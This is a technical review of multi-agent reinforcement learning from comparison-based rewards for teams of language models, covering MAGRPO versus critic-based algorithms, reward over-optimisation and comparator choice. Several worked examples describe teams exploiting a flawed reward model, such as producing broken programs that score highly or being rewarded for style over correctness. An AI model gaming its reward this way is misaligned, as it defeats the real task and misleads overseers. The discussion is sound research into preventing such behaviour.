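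The comparison also suggests that teams can learn more than they do from a reward based only on the final outcome. MARLHF's labels compare whole team results, so they have the same weakness as an outcome reward. Chen and colleagues did not train a team on comparisons, but their environment would suit such a test well. A program could label pairs by either the final choice or the value of the information exchanged, and teams trained on each kind of label could then be tested on the same seven unfamiliar tasks.

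## Tests that change the learning algorithm

In the main experiments with language models, the decentralised MARLHF teams learned with MAGRPO. Liu and colleagues also replaced MAGRPO with two algorithms that use a critic, leaving the rest of the loop unchanged. One of these, CoLLM-CC, had trained better teams than MAGRPO on the fixed reward in all four tasks, but it trained much worse teams on the learned reward. On three tasks, the team scored lower than it had before training.

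### Why QMIX suits games but not text

QMIX, the algorithm behind MAGPIE, is a value-based method, so each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Because of the constraint on the mixing network, these separate choices also form the joint action with the network's highest estimated value. On the phone production line, each of the three agents can therefore compare just three speeds instead of searching all 27 combinations.

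A language model's action is a whole answer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and answers of up to 256 tokens, the number of possible answers has more than 1,300 digits. No network can list a value for each, and even if a network could score any given answer, finding the one with the highest score would be hard. Treating each token as a separate action reduces the number of possible actions to 150,000, but an answer then takes up to 256 steps and the reward comes only at the end. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, warn that this makes credit assignment extremely sparse and uninformative.

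The preference study dismisses value-based methods for these reasons. The argument is convincing for whole answers, but the study doesn't test any value-based methods.

Policy-gradient methods work without a list of values. The model samples an answer, and training makes that answer more or less likely depending on its advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. MAGRPO and the two CoLLM algorithms use this approach, but they get the expected result from different sources.

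### Group averages and critics

MAGRPO lets the team attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the expectation. For attempt $g$ out of $G$, with total predicted reward $\widetilde R^{(g)}$, the advantage is

$$\widetilde A^{(g)} = \widetilde R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g'=1}^{G}\widetilde R^{(g')}.$$

Suppose four attempts score 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. Both agents receive the same advantage for each attempt, even if only one of them did well.

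Liu and colleagues multiply these advantages by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, because the average includes each attempt's own score. The best attempt's advantage becomes 0.4, which is its lead over the mean of the other three.

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in the formula that *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives for teams of language models. The four advantages then become about 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34, whatever the scale of the reward. This is useful with a learned reward, whose scale can be arbitrary. But a group scoring 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 also produces advantages about as large, even if the differences of 0.01 are pure noise.

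CoLLM-CC gets its expectation from a critic, a language model trained to predict future reward from the joint history. Its advantage at turn $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - V_\phi(\mathbf{h}_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the turn and $V_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. If the critic expected 1.0, the turn earned 0.4 and the critic now expects another 0.9, the advantage is 0.3 (without discounting). Training also adjusts the critic to make the square of this difference small.

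CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, which takes only that agent's history as input. Estimating value this way is harder over several turns, because the same local history can lead to different results when the partner changes its behaviour.

#### When a critic is worth its cost

Group averages become expensive when a task has several turns. After the first turn, each of the $K$ attempts has led to a different conversation, and each conversation then needs $K$ new attempts. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, Liu and colleagues calculate that one task takes

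$$\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

model calls. For two agents making four attempts each time, this is 8 calls for one turn, 40 for two and 680 for four. An algorithm with a critic can learn from a single four-turn conversation, which takes 8 calls.

The extra calls make the learning signal less noisy. If all the conversations were independent, the variance of the update at the first turn would fall by a factor of $K^H$. The real reduction is smaller because conversations with the same beginning usually have related results.

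With fixed rewards, the critic helped most in a four-turn *Minecraft* task in which two agents with different materials build a word out of blocks. CoLLM-CC's structures overlapped the target by 68.5%, compared with 50.6% for MAGRPO, which made only two attempts per turn to limit computation. In another four-turn task, building a house while fighting off spiders, CoLLM-CC led by only 1.8 points. Each test set contained only two structures, so these results are rough.

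In a two-turn version of the coding task, the final pass rates were close, at 75.2% for CoLLM-CC and 74.3% for MAGRPO. CoLLM-CC settled after about 2,000 steps, compared with about 5,000 for MAGRPO, but it required training a critic and keeping it in memory. Training on that task took 11.1 hours with CoLLM-CC, 13.4 with CoLLM-DC and 4.5 with MAGRPO.

### The ranking reverses on the learned reward

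The table combines the preference study's results for the three algorithms on both rewards. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Algorithm | Reward | Summaries | Code pass rate | Function calls | Travel pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | – | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MAGRPO | Fixed | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| MAGRPO | Learned | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
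| CoLLM-CC | Fixed | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| CoLLM-CC | Learned | 23.9 | 46.5 | 7.2 | 37.5 |
| CoLLM-DC | Fixed | 95.4 | 59.3 | 28.7 | 42.8 |
| CoLLM-DC | Learned | 26.7 | 38.9 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

MAGRPO loses between 6 and 21 points when it switches from the fixed to the learned reward, while CoLLM-CC loses between 29 and 71. Anyone who tested only CoLLM-CC would have concluded that learned rewards don't work for these teams.

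The collapse is too large to be noise on at least three tasks. On summaries, CoLLM-CC trails MAGRPO on the learned reward by 62 points. By the same rough calculation as for the main results, the gap is more than four standard errors on function calls, more than five on travel, and just under two on code. CoLLM-CC's leads on the fixed reward are less certain, since those on code, function calls and travel are each smaller than two standard errors.

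Training with CoLLM-CC on the learned reward clearly made the travel team worse than the untrained pair, by 28.7 points. The 5.6-point loss on function calls is probably real, but the 3.5-point loss on code is about half a test problem and could easily be chance.

Some of the fixed-reward scores may come from a different set-up than the rest. The summary scores of MAGRPO, CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC are identical to those in the January paper, although that paper tested on 100 posts and the preference study on 250. CoLLM-CC's code score of 75.2% is also identical, although the January paper paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one and used two turns. Function calls and travel planning were not among the January tasks, so the reversal on those two doesn't depend on older scores.

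CoLLM-DC's results are less informative about learned rewards, because this algorithm performed poorly even with the fixed reward. Its travel team then passed 42.8% of the tests, far fewer than the untrained pair.

### How a critic can go wrong

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to compounding errors. Early in training, the reward model is inaccurate. The critic learns to predict the reward model's scores and adds errors of its own, and the agents then learn from the critic's predictions. The reward model also changes between rounds, so the critic has to keep adjusting to new scores. They observed less stable training with both critic-based algorithms, which fits this account.

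An invented example shows how a critic's predictions could become outdated. Suppose retraining the reward model adds 5 to the scores of the four attempts from before, which were 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The mean rises to 5.9, and MAGRPO's advantages remain 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. A critic trained before the shift still predicts 0.9, so it produces advantages of 5.3, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.7. Training now makes all four attempts more likely, including the worst, and the differences between their advantages are small compared with the shared error of 5. Liu and colleagues don't report how far their reward model's scores moved.

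Shifts like this are possible because comparisons don't determine the constant added to the reward. In the MARLHF loop, each task has its own undetermined constant, because both attempts in a pair always answer the same task. A reward model could score all plans for one trip around 6 and all plans for another around −2 without contradicting any comparison. MAGRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so these constants cancel out. A critic has to learn each task's constant and relearn it whenever it shifts. This may be the most important difference between the algorithms here, because a fixed reward has no arbitrary constants to learn.

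In a task with one turn, the critic makes its prediction before it sees the answer, so its error is the same for every answer. The effects of this error on training cancel over a very large number of samples. With only a few samples they don't, and the agents can drift towards whatever they happened to write. If the critic's prediction is too high, training makes every sampled answer less likely, and the lost probability can go to worse answers than any of those sampled. With several turns, the prediction $V_\phi(\mathbf{h}_{t+1})$ also depends on what the agents just wrote, so an error there can favour the wrong answer even on average.

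#### Other possible causes

On summaries, CoLLM-CC stayed within about a point of the untrained pair. Inaccurate rewards alone can't explain this, because MAGRPO reached 86.3% on the same task with a learned reward, which shows that comparisons can produce a usable reward model for it.

Still, the two algorithms may not have learned from equally good reward models, because each run collects comparisons of its own team's attempts. If a team gets worse early on, its later comparisons contain fewer good attempts, so the reward model learns less from them and the team has a harder time recovering. A small initial problem with the critic could therefore grow into a large difference between the algorithms.

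Tuning is another possible explanation. In the January code experiment, the critic-based algorithms made 80 passes over the problems, compared with 8 for MAGRPO, because they get fewer samples from each pass. They also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a quarter of MAGRPO's. The preference study lists a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for code, function calls and travel, with 2 to 4 passes, apparently per round. It gives no separate settings for the critic-based versions. If those versions used the listed values, the agents took larger steps than in January and the critic had much less training.

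The function-call results on the fixed reward suggest that such details matter a lot. Both agents receive the same prompt and seem to answer in a single turn, so before they answer, a central critic has no information that an individual agent's critic lacks. Yet CoLLM-CC scored 53.4% and CoLLM-DC scored 28.7%. Something other than information must have caused this difference, and it could also have affected the runs on the learned reward.

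#### Isolating the cause

A cleaner experiment would train one reward model, freeze it, use it to train both MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC, and tune both equally carefully. If CoLLM-CC then did well, the original collapse was caused by either the changing reward or poor tuning. Repeating the full loop with the new settings would show which.

If CoLLM-CC still failed, the researchers could score a few reference answers to each task with the reward model and subtract their average from that task's predicted rewards. This would remove each task's arbitrary reward level without changing the differences between answers. If CoLLM-CC then recovered, the failure would have come from the critic's errors in estimating those levels rather than from the reward model's scores for the answers.

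The opposite test would use the fixed reward and add a random constant for each task, redrawn at the start of every round. This reward would still rank all answers to a task perfectly, and the constants would not affect MAGRPO. If CoLLM-CC collapsed, shifts in the reward level would be enough to explain the problem, without any mistakes in the reward model.

### Critics with learned rewards in games

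The game experiments show that critics and value estimates can work with a learned reward. Bui and colleagues trained StarCraft teams with PPO and a shared critic, and MAGPIE used QMIX.

MAGPIE recalculates stored rewards as its reward model changes, so that it doesn't train its value estimates on outdated scores. Christiano and colleagues also trained their single Atari agents with a critic, but they rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread because comparisons don't determine the reward's level. Liu and colleagues mention no such step for their critics.

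None of these studies includes the ideal comparison, between two algorithms trained on the same learned reward. Mu and colleagues and Caftory and colleagues each tried a second algorithm, but only on a fixed reward. Bui and colleagues come closest by switching from a shared signal to individual ones, which had a small effect compared with the collapse of the language-model teams.

Critics may also work better in games because generating episodes takes little computation. A StarCraft critic can learn from a very large number of situations, whereas a critic for travel planning has 60 training tasks. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from the same laboratory as CoLLM, reports the most pronounced improvement over simpler critics in multi-turn tasks with rich context, where MAGRPO also requires the most computation. A learned reward for long tasks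 would therefore need either a critic that can handle it or a way to form groups with less computation.

### Weaknesses of group averages

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) justifies using MAGRPO by calling a centralised critic "expensive and unstable at LLM scale". Such critics do require substantial computing resources, but CoLLM-CC's results on fixed rewards don't support the claim that they are generally unstable.

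Removing the critic can itself cause instability. *MAGRPO* (2026) describes a different algorithm with the same name, which controls wireless networks and also replaces a central critic with group averages. Its agents first train with a critic. After the critic is removed, a penalty on large policy changes steadies their simultaneous updates.

A single bad score can also distort a group average. If the reward model mistakenly gives the fourth attempt 5.0 instead of 0.6, the mean rises to 2.0 and the advantages become −0.8, −1.2, −1.0 and 3.0. Training then discourages the best attempt and strongly encourages the worst. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work on teams of language models rarely deals with the robustness of group-relative training, and adds techniques to stabilise this training. The problem is more pressing with learned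 rewards, because a reward model can badly overrate an unfamiliar answer.

### Optimising a flawed reward too hard

A better learning algorithm can make a team perform worse if the reward model has flaws. The algorithm maximises predicted reward, and once the team has made the ordinary improvements, the highest-scoring policies may be ones that the reward model overrates. Predicted reward then keeps rising while true reward falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

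The usual protection is a penalty for leaving a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the model before this training. The team maximises its predicted reward minus $\eta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where a larger $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. If the team can represent any distribution over answers, the best policy for this goal is

$$\pi^*(\mathbf{a}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{a})\, e^{\widetilde R(\mathbf{a})/\eta}.$$

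A hypothetical coding team illustrates how the penalty works. Under its reference policy, 90% of programs are ordinary and have a true reward of 1, while 9.9% are good and have a true reward of 2. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% are broken but include an impressive-looking call to the helper. The reward model gives these programs a 3, although their true reward is 0.

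| Penalty $\eta$ | Share of broken programs | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 1.97 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 3.00 | 0.01 |

With a strong penalty, the team stays close to its starting point and improves little. Weakening the penalty helps at first because good programs become more common, but if it is weakened too far, broken programs dominate. The predicted reward rises with each row of the table, so a researcher who chose a team by that column alone would choose the worst one.

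The penalty works here because broken programs are rare under the reference policy. It would do little against a mistake that the reference policy already makes often. It also penalizes excellent programs as much as equally rare broken ones, so it holds back real improvements.

In MARLHF, Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 and subtract the penalty directly from each attempt's advantage. The best of the four attempts in the earlier example has a corrected advantage of 0.4. The penalty cancels this once the team is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to produce that attempt, since $0.1 \times \ln 55 \approx 0.4$. This ratio is for the joint answer, so two agents reach it when each is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write its own part.

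The penalty of 0.1 is weak in the table but may not be weak elsewhere, because only its size relative to the reward matters. Doubling all predicted rewards has the same effect as halving $\eta$. Reward models trained on labels without noise tend to predict larger rewards as training continues, because widening the gap between winner and loser always lowers the loss a little. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation keeps this growth from weakening the penalty. Liu and colleagues do this on every task except travel.

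Other teams of language models train with weaker penalties. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, includes group-relative training with a penalty coefficient of 0.02, eight attempts per task and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the rate Liu and colleagues use on three of their tasks. Its agents learn from the outcome in the environment, so the coefficient can't simply be carried over to MARLHF, where agents can exploit a learned reward.

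The clearest multi-agent evidence for such a penalty comes from Zhang and colleagues' *Overcooked* teams, which scored nothing when the penalty was weak or absent. Liu and colleagues don't vary $\eta$, so it's unclear how much their results depend on it. Their loop also guards against broken programs by comparing the team's latest attempts in each new round. When broken programs become common and lose their comparisons, the reward model can learn to score them lower. A reward model trained only once would not get this correction.

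Over-optimisation could also have contributed to CoLLM-CC's collapse. It would leave the team with a high predicted reward and a low true one, whereas a critic that fails to guide training would leave both low. The published comparison of algorithms gives only the true scores. On summaries, the team ended so close to its starting point that the critic more likely failed to guide training. Either problem could explain the travel team's loss of nearly 29 points.

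## Tests that change the comparator and the comparison data

In the MARLHF loop, the comparator normally supplies half of the attempts that the reward model learns from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for teams by changing the comparator and the number and age of the comparisons, while keeping MAGRPO as the learning algorithm.

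### Larger comparators

By default, the comparator is the agents' own current model, so the same team produces both attempts. Liu and colleagues also tried models from the same family with about two and four times as many parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is presumably far more capable than any of them. These comparators also work in pairs, with neither member seeing what the other writes, except in the last row of the table, where a single centralised model writes the comparator's whole answer. The agents are always a decentralised pair, and all scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

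| Comparator | Summaries | Code pass rate | Function calls | Travel pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained pair) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Agents' current model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Twice the size | 66.9 | 48.8 | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| Four times the size | 66.5 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.1 | 63.5 | 21.8 | 71.2 |
| Centralised model | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |

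On summaries, the team scored at least 16 points lower with each of the three larger comparators than with the default. The results on the other tasks are less clear. By the same rough calculation as for the main results, the twice-size comparator's losses are a little over two standard errors on travel (14.1 points) and about one and a half on code (12.2 points). On function calls, all three results are within one standard error of the default. DeepSeek's small gains on code and travel are also within one standard error.

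Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a capacity gap, since small agents may be unable to do what a stronger comparator does. If that were the whole explanation, more capable comparators should do more harm. But on travel, the twice-size model was the worst of the three and DeepSeek was the best.

On the summary task, the larger comparators may even have been too weak. The fixed reward for that task depends mostly on the relative lengths of the two summaries, and a model cannot know the preferred proportions without training. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model that wrote both summaries scored only 30.3. Once the agents had learned the proportions, they would probably beat such a comparator nearly every time. Most of the reward model's training comparisons would then pair good proportions with bad ones, so it would learn little about how to rank two attempts that are both nearly right.

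### Newer versions of the agents

The comparators in the table also differ in more than size. The default one improves along with the agents, while the larger ones apparently stay fixed. To vary the comparator's age separately, Liu and colleagues used the untrained, previous-round and current versions of the agents' model as comparators. Newer versions produced better teams on summaries, code and function calls, but there was no consistent trend on travel.

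Some of the apparent harm from size may therefore come from comparing the agents with a model that never improves. A fair test of size would compare an untrained pair of small models with an untrained pair of larger ones. Liu and colleagues graph both pairs, but in their discussion they compare the larger models with the current agents.

They attribute the benefit of newer checkpoints to the higher quality of the attempts. A current checkpoint is also about as skilled as the agents, which may matter as much. They mention another comparator of this kind, the current model sampled at a higher temperature to make its answers more varied. It should produce attempts that the agents could plausibly make themselves, though perhaps more of them would be bad.

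Pairs from a single model also have a weakness, because both answers may be equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a question that "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" both answer correctly. The reward model gave them 7.469 and 7.719 points. If a method labels the higher-scoring answer the winner and the other the loser, it trains the model to widen a gap that reflects only wording. Liu and colleagues' labels don't include the size of the winner's lead, so near-ties could have a similar effect.

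### Centralised comparators and the realizability gap

With MARLHF, the centralised comparator gave the worst result of all the comparators on summaries, code and function calls, even though it has access to both halves of its answer and so should give the agents good examples of coordination. On code, the trained team passed 20.3% of the tests, down from 50.0% before training. The share of programs in which `main` made valid use of the helper also fell, from 18.4% to 14.3%.

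The centralised comparator has about as many parameters as the two agents together, so it is about the same size as each member of the twice-size pair and may well be the same model. Comparing those two rows therefore gives a rough idea of what the extra information does. On code, the extra information lowered the score by 28.5 points, about four standard errors. The differences on function calls and travel are no larger than noise and have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern when they used larger models in both roles.

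They call the underlying problem an information and realizability gap. If $\Pi$ is the set of joint policies that the agents can represent, $J$ the expected true reward and $\varpi$ the comparator's policy, one can write the gap as

$$J(\varpi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

Small models have a smaller $\Pi$ than large ones. Acting separately shrinks it further, because $\Pi$ then contains only products of local policies.

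The gap alone doesn't explain why the trained team gets worse, because a perfectly accurate reward model would still rank the agents' own attempts correctly, however good the comparator was. An invented coding problem shows how the gap could make the team worse when the reward model is imperfect.

Suppose there are two ways to divide the program. In the simple design, the helper does something obvious, both agents guess its interface correctly, and the program scores 3. In the ambitious design, the functions exchange several values, and the program scores 4 if both functions use the same order for them and 1 if they don't. A centralised comparator writes both functions, so it always gets 4. Agents who write separately agree on the order a quarter of the time, so they average $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1.75$.

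The annotator prefers the comparator's ambitious programs to the agents' simple ones. If the reward model learns to recognise the ambitious design but not whether the two halves fit together, it will also give high scores to the agents' mismatched attempts. Training then lowers the team's average from 3 to 1.75, even though every label was correct. Later rounds would include comparisons that mismatched programs lose, but with only 4 new pairs per round, the reward model might not learn the difference in time.

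This fits the results on code, where separate authors have to agree on an interface. The travel prompts specify exactly which fields each agent should fill, so a centralised plan splits easily into two parts that the agents could have written. That may be why the centralised comparator did less harm on the travel tasks.

Using newer checkpoints in the centralised comparator made little difference on code and function calls. This also suggests that limited information is part of the problem, since a newer model with access to all the information still does things that separate agents can't.

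One could test the role of size by keeping an 8-billion-parameter comparator and increasing only the agents from 4 to 8 billion parameters. If capacity is the problem, the larger agents should benefit more from the comparator. When Liu and colleagues trained teams with larger agents, the teams' scores rose steadily on function calls and travel but fell on code. In those experiments, though, the default comparator is the current team, so the comparator grew along with the agents.

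### A comparator that always wins

If the comparator wins every comparison, a reward model can fit the labels by recognising the comparator's style, without learning which of the agents' own attempts is better. This may be another cause, but no experiment on teams has tested for it.

Suppose the agents' attempts are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, while the comparator's programs are always worth 4 and begin with a long comment. A reward model could give 5 points for the comment and nothing for anything else. Its loss would be 0.007 on each of the three pairs. A reward model that predicted the true scores would have a higher average loss, 0.163, because the gaps between winner and loser would be smaller. Multiplying the true scores by 5 would reduce this to 0.002. The labels are therefore consistent with rewarding either quality or the comment, and a comment is much easier to detect than a bug.

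With this reward model, all of the agents' attempts score 0, so their group-relative advantages are also 0. Real scores would differ slightly by accident, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn these small differences into full-sized advantages.

#### What the reward model learns with unlimited data

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what the reward model learns in the ideal case. They train a small language model, the student, to write like a larger one, the teacher. A reward model learns from pairs in which the teacher's answer always counts as the winner. In the notation used here, with the comparator as the teacher and the agents as the student, their result is

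$$\widetilde R^*(\mathbf a) = \log \frac{\varpi(\mathbf a)}{\pi(\mathbf a)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant for each task. The reward depends on how typical an answer is of the comparator. An answer that the comparator writes four times as often as the agents gets $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ points, whether or not it is correct.

The ideal reward model therefore ranks the agents' own attempts by how closely they resemble the comparator's. This is useful if the comparator is good and the agents can do what it does. In the coding example it would be harmful, because the centralised comparator never writes the simple program that suits the agents best, so that program would get a very low reward.

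This kind of training can work well for a single model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 Chat as the teacher and always treated its answers as better than the student's. A 7-billion-parameter student improved from 48.7 to 50.8 on a chat test scored by another language model, while the teacher scored 51.7. But the researchers used about 200,000 teacher answers and first trained the student to imitate them. Without this imitation step, the student scored 49.7. They think this was because the reward model could tell teacher and student apart too easily early in training. Liu and colleagues' reward model learns from a handful of pairs, and they describe no such preparation for their agents.

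#### How much style reveals

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs in which a larger model's answer is the winner by definition and a smaller model's is the loser. If a feature such as bold type appears in a share $p_w$ of the winning model's answers and $p_l$ of the losing model's, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

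$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

The guess is based on the feature when only one of the two answers has it, and is random otherwise. If 90% of one model's answers and 20% of the other's have the feature, the guess is right 85% of the time.

The same argument extends to a comparator that wins only a share $q$ of its comparisons. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the comparator's answers and $p_a$ of the agents', and has nothing to do with which attempt is better, the probability becomes

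$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|2q-1|\,|p_c - p_a|.$$

With the same two shares, a comparator that wins 80% of the time lowers the figure to 71%. When the comparator is the agents' current model, both factors are zero and style provides no information. A comparator that nearly always loses is as bad as one that nearly always wins, which could matter on summaries if the larger models came to perform worse than the trained agents.

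Liu and colleagues' selection rule could make the problem worse. The rule favours pairs with high-scoring winners, and if the comparator is the stronger side, most of those winners will come from it. The comparator could then win nearly every pair used to train the reward model, even if it wins far fewer of the pairs the annotator labels.

Curci and colleagues found that style predicted the label in practice. On school mathematics problems, they trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold type and hash marks, leaving out length. The classifier scored a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for another.

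Training on comparisons made without a judge also helped little. A 1-billion-parameter model's average score across four tests changed by −0.1 points when it learned from fixed pairs of models, compared with a gain of 4.8 points when it learned from many models' answers judged by a language model. Curci and colleagues trained four models on unjudged answers from nine models. The average result improved for three of them, but the gains were still much smaller than those from judged data.

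These experiments used direct preference training, and the labels reflected only which model wrote the answer. MARLHF's annotator scores the answers themselves, so its labels contain some information about quality whenever the comparator can lose. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a separate reward model trained on winning answers that were mostly sycophantic. That model failed to rank answers correctly when the better ones were not sycophantic.

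Stronger models are sometimes adequate comparators for single models too. In *More is Less* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several sources of training pairs for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own worked about as well as pairing two of the model's own answers. In safety training, the GPT-4o pairs worked much worse, and the trained models gave in to harmful requests more often. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models had learned superficial differences in style.

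Their safest models learned from pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model. The formula accounts for both this result and Curci and colleagues' finding that more models are better, although the two seem to conflict. When one model writes both answers, its style can't show which answer won. When many models each win some comparisons and lose others, style is a weaker clue to the winner than it is with a fixed pair of models.

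#### Does this explain the team results?

DeepSeek presumably won most of its comparisons on code, yet the team trained with it scored 63.5%, slightly above the default. A comparator that usually wins therefore doesn't by itself ruin the training. This may be because the agents produce both attempts in the first round, whatever the comparator is. If the runs last four rounds, 4 of the 16 pairs compare two of the agents' own attempts.

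Researchers could help settle the question by counting how often the comparator wins among the pairs they keep, and by testing the reward model on fresh pairs in which the agents wrote both attempts. If a reward model trained with a larger comparator ranks its training pairs almost perfectly but does little better than chance on the agents' own attempts, it has learned to recognise the comparator.

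### Old and new comparisons

The agents' own behaviour changes during training, so comparisons also become outdated. Using the default comparator, Liu and colleagues tested three ways of collecting comparisons. In the first, the agents produced 80 pairs before training, and the reward model learned from the 16 with the highest-scoring winners. In the second, the agents produced 20 pairs in each of four rounds, and the method added the best 4 from each round to the store. The third, which is the default, gradually reduces the weight of older pairs.

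| Comparisons | Summaries | Code pass rate | Function calls | Travel pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collected before training | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Four rounds, equal weights | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| Four rounds, older pairs weigh less | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |

Collecting pairs in rounds gave better results on all four tasks than collecting the same number all at once. With pairs collected all at once, the team finished below its untrained score on every task except summaries. The function-call score was 14.8% with rounds and 7.5% without, a difference of a little over two standard errors. The difference on code is larger but less certain because there are only 16 test problems.

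When training proceeds in rounds, the new attempts come from a better team, and updating the reward model can correct mistakes that the team has started to exploit. These corrections can be important. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, the student began to produce excessively long answers after about 300 steps with a frozen reward model, but training remained stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating it.

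Another test by Liu and colleagues suggests that the age of the attempts also matters. They still trained in rounds but gave the reward model pairs from one or more rounds earlier. As the pairs got older, performance fell on code and function calls but hardly changed on summaries. Their explanation for the summary result is that the agents learn that task quickly, so even early rounds contain many good attempts.

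Single models also benefit from fresh comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that direct preference training in rounds consistently beat training on a fixed dataset across model sizes, and attributes the gain to the additional preference information. Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs equal, so extra labels can't explain their result.

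*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that a model's own fresh answers help mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The team results are roughly consistent with this, since older pairs hurt performance on code and function calls but not on summaries. However, a formula scores the summaries too, so they are a poor example of an open-ended task.

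*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that collecting fresh comparisons requires an annotator to be available throughout training. A less demanding compromise is to collect one batch of the model's own answers before training begins and mix it with existing data.

#### How much of the old data to keep

In the default set-up, each round multiplies the weight of older pairs by 0.8. By the fourth round, the newest pairs have 34% of the total weight and those from the first round have 17%, compared with 25% each under equal weights. This modest change raised the score by a surprising 10.3 points on summaries and 7.9 on function calls. The gain on function calls is about two standard errors, so luck may account for part of it, and Liu and colleagues also tuned the weighting.

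They attribute the benefit of this store to its broader coverage, which gives the reward model more varied examples. Broader coverage is a good reason to prefer this store to one with only the newest pairs, but it can't explain why this store beat equal weights, because reducing the weight of older pairs makes the effective data less varied. More likely, the right balance preserves enough variety without letting outdated pairs dominate. The best multiplier for MARLHF was above 0.5 on all four tasks, so keeping substantial weight on old data seems to help.

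Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the same choice with a single model and a separate reward model. A larger reward model served as the annotator. The experiment had four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and most results are averages over eight runs. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Training on a random sample from all rounds, the same size as one round's data, worked only slightly better than training on the newest round alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than the mix of older and newer comparisons.

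Improvements levelled off after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart from the original policy in every round, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Liu and colleagues' agents instead keep their learned policies between rounds, which saves training but makes an early mistake harder to undo.

Ma and colleagues also kept old comparisons, because a reward model trained only on the student's latest answers could lose the ability to detect a type of mistake that the student had temporarily stopped making. They replaced half of each reward-model training batch with recent earlier pairs, but still trained the student only on its new answers. This raised results by 1 to 2 percentage points with the same amount of reward-model training, and the reward model's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead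 of six times.

### More pairs do not always help

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset collected before training. More pairs generally improved the team on summaries and function calls, and MARLHF benefited more than direct preference training. On travel, performance rose between roughly 40 and 100 pairs and fell beyond 120. On code, additional pairs didn't help, and the team always ended up with one agent doing all the work.

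They attribute the failure on code to the untrained model's lack of cooperation. The reward model can't learn what good collaboration looks like by comparing two programs in which the second agent does everything, and collecting more such pairs doesn't change that. This is the coverage problem from Zhang and colleagues' theory.

But collaboration can't have been completely missing from the data. On the test problems, the untrained pair's `main` made valid use of the helper in 18.4% of programs. If the training problems are similar, 80 comparison pairs contain about 29 such programs, and the bonus for using the helper should make them more likely to be selected. Either most of them failed their tests and so were not selected, or the reward model learned from them and the agents still settled on the easier solution. Reporting how many of the selected winners use the helper would show which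 happened.

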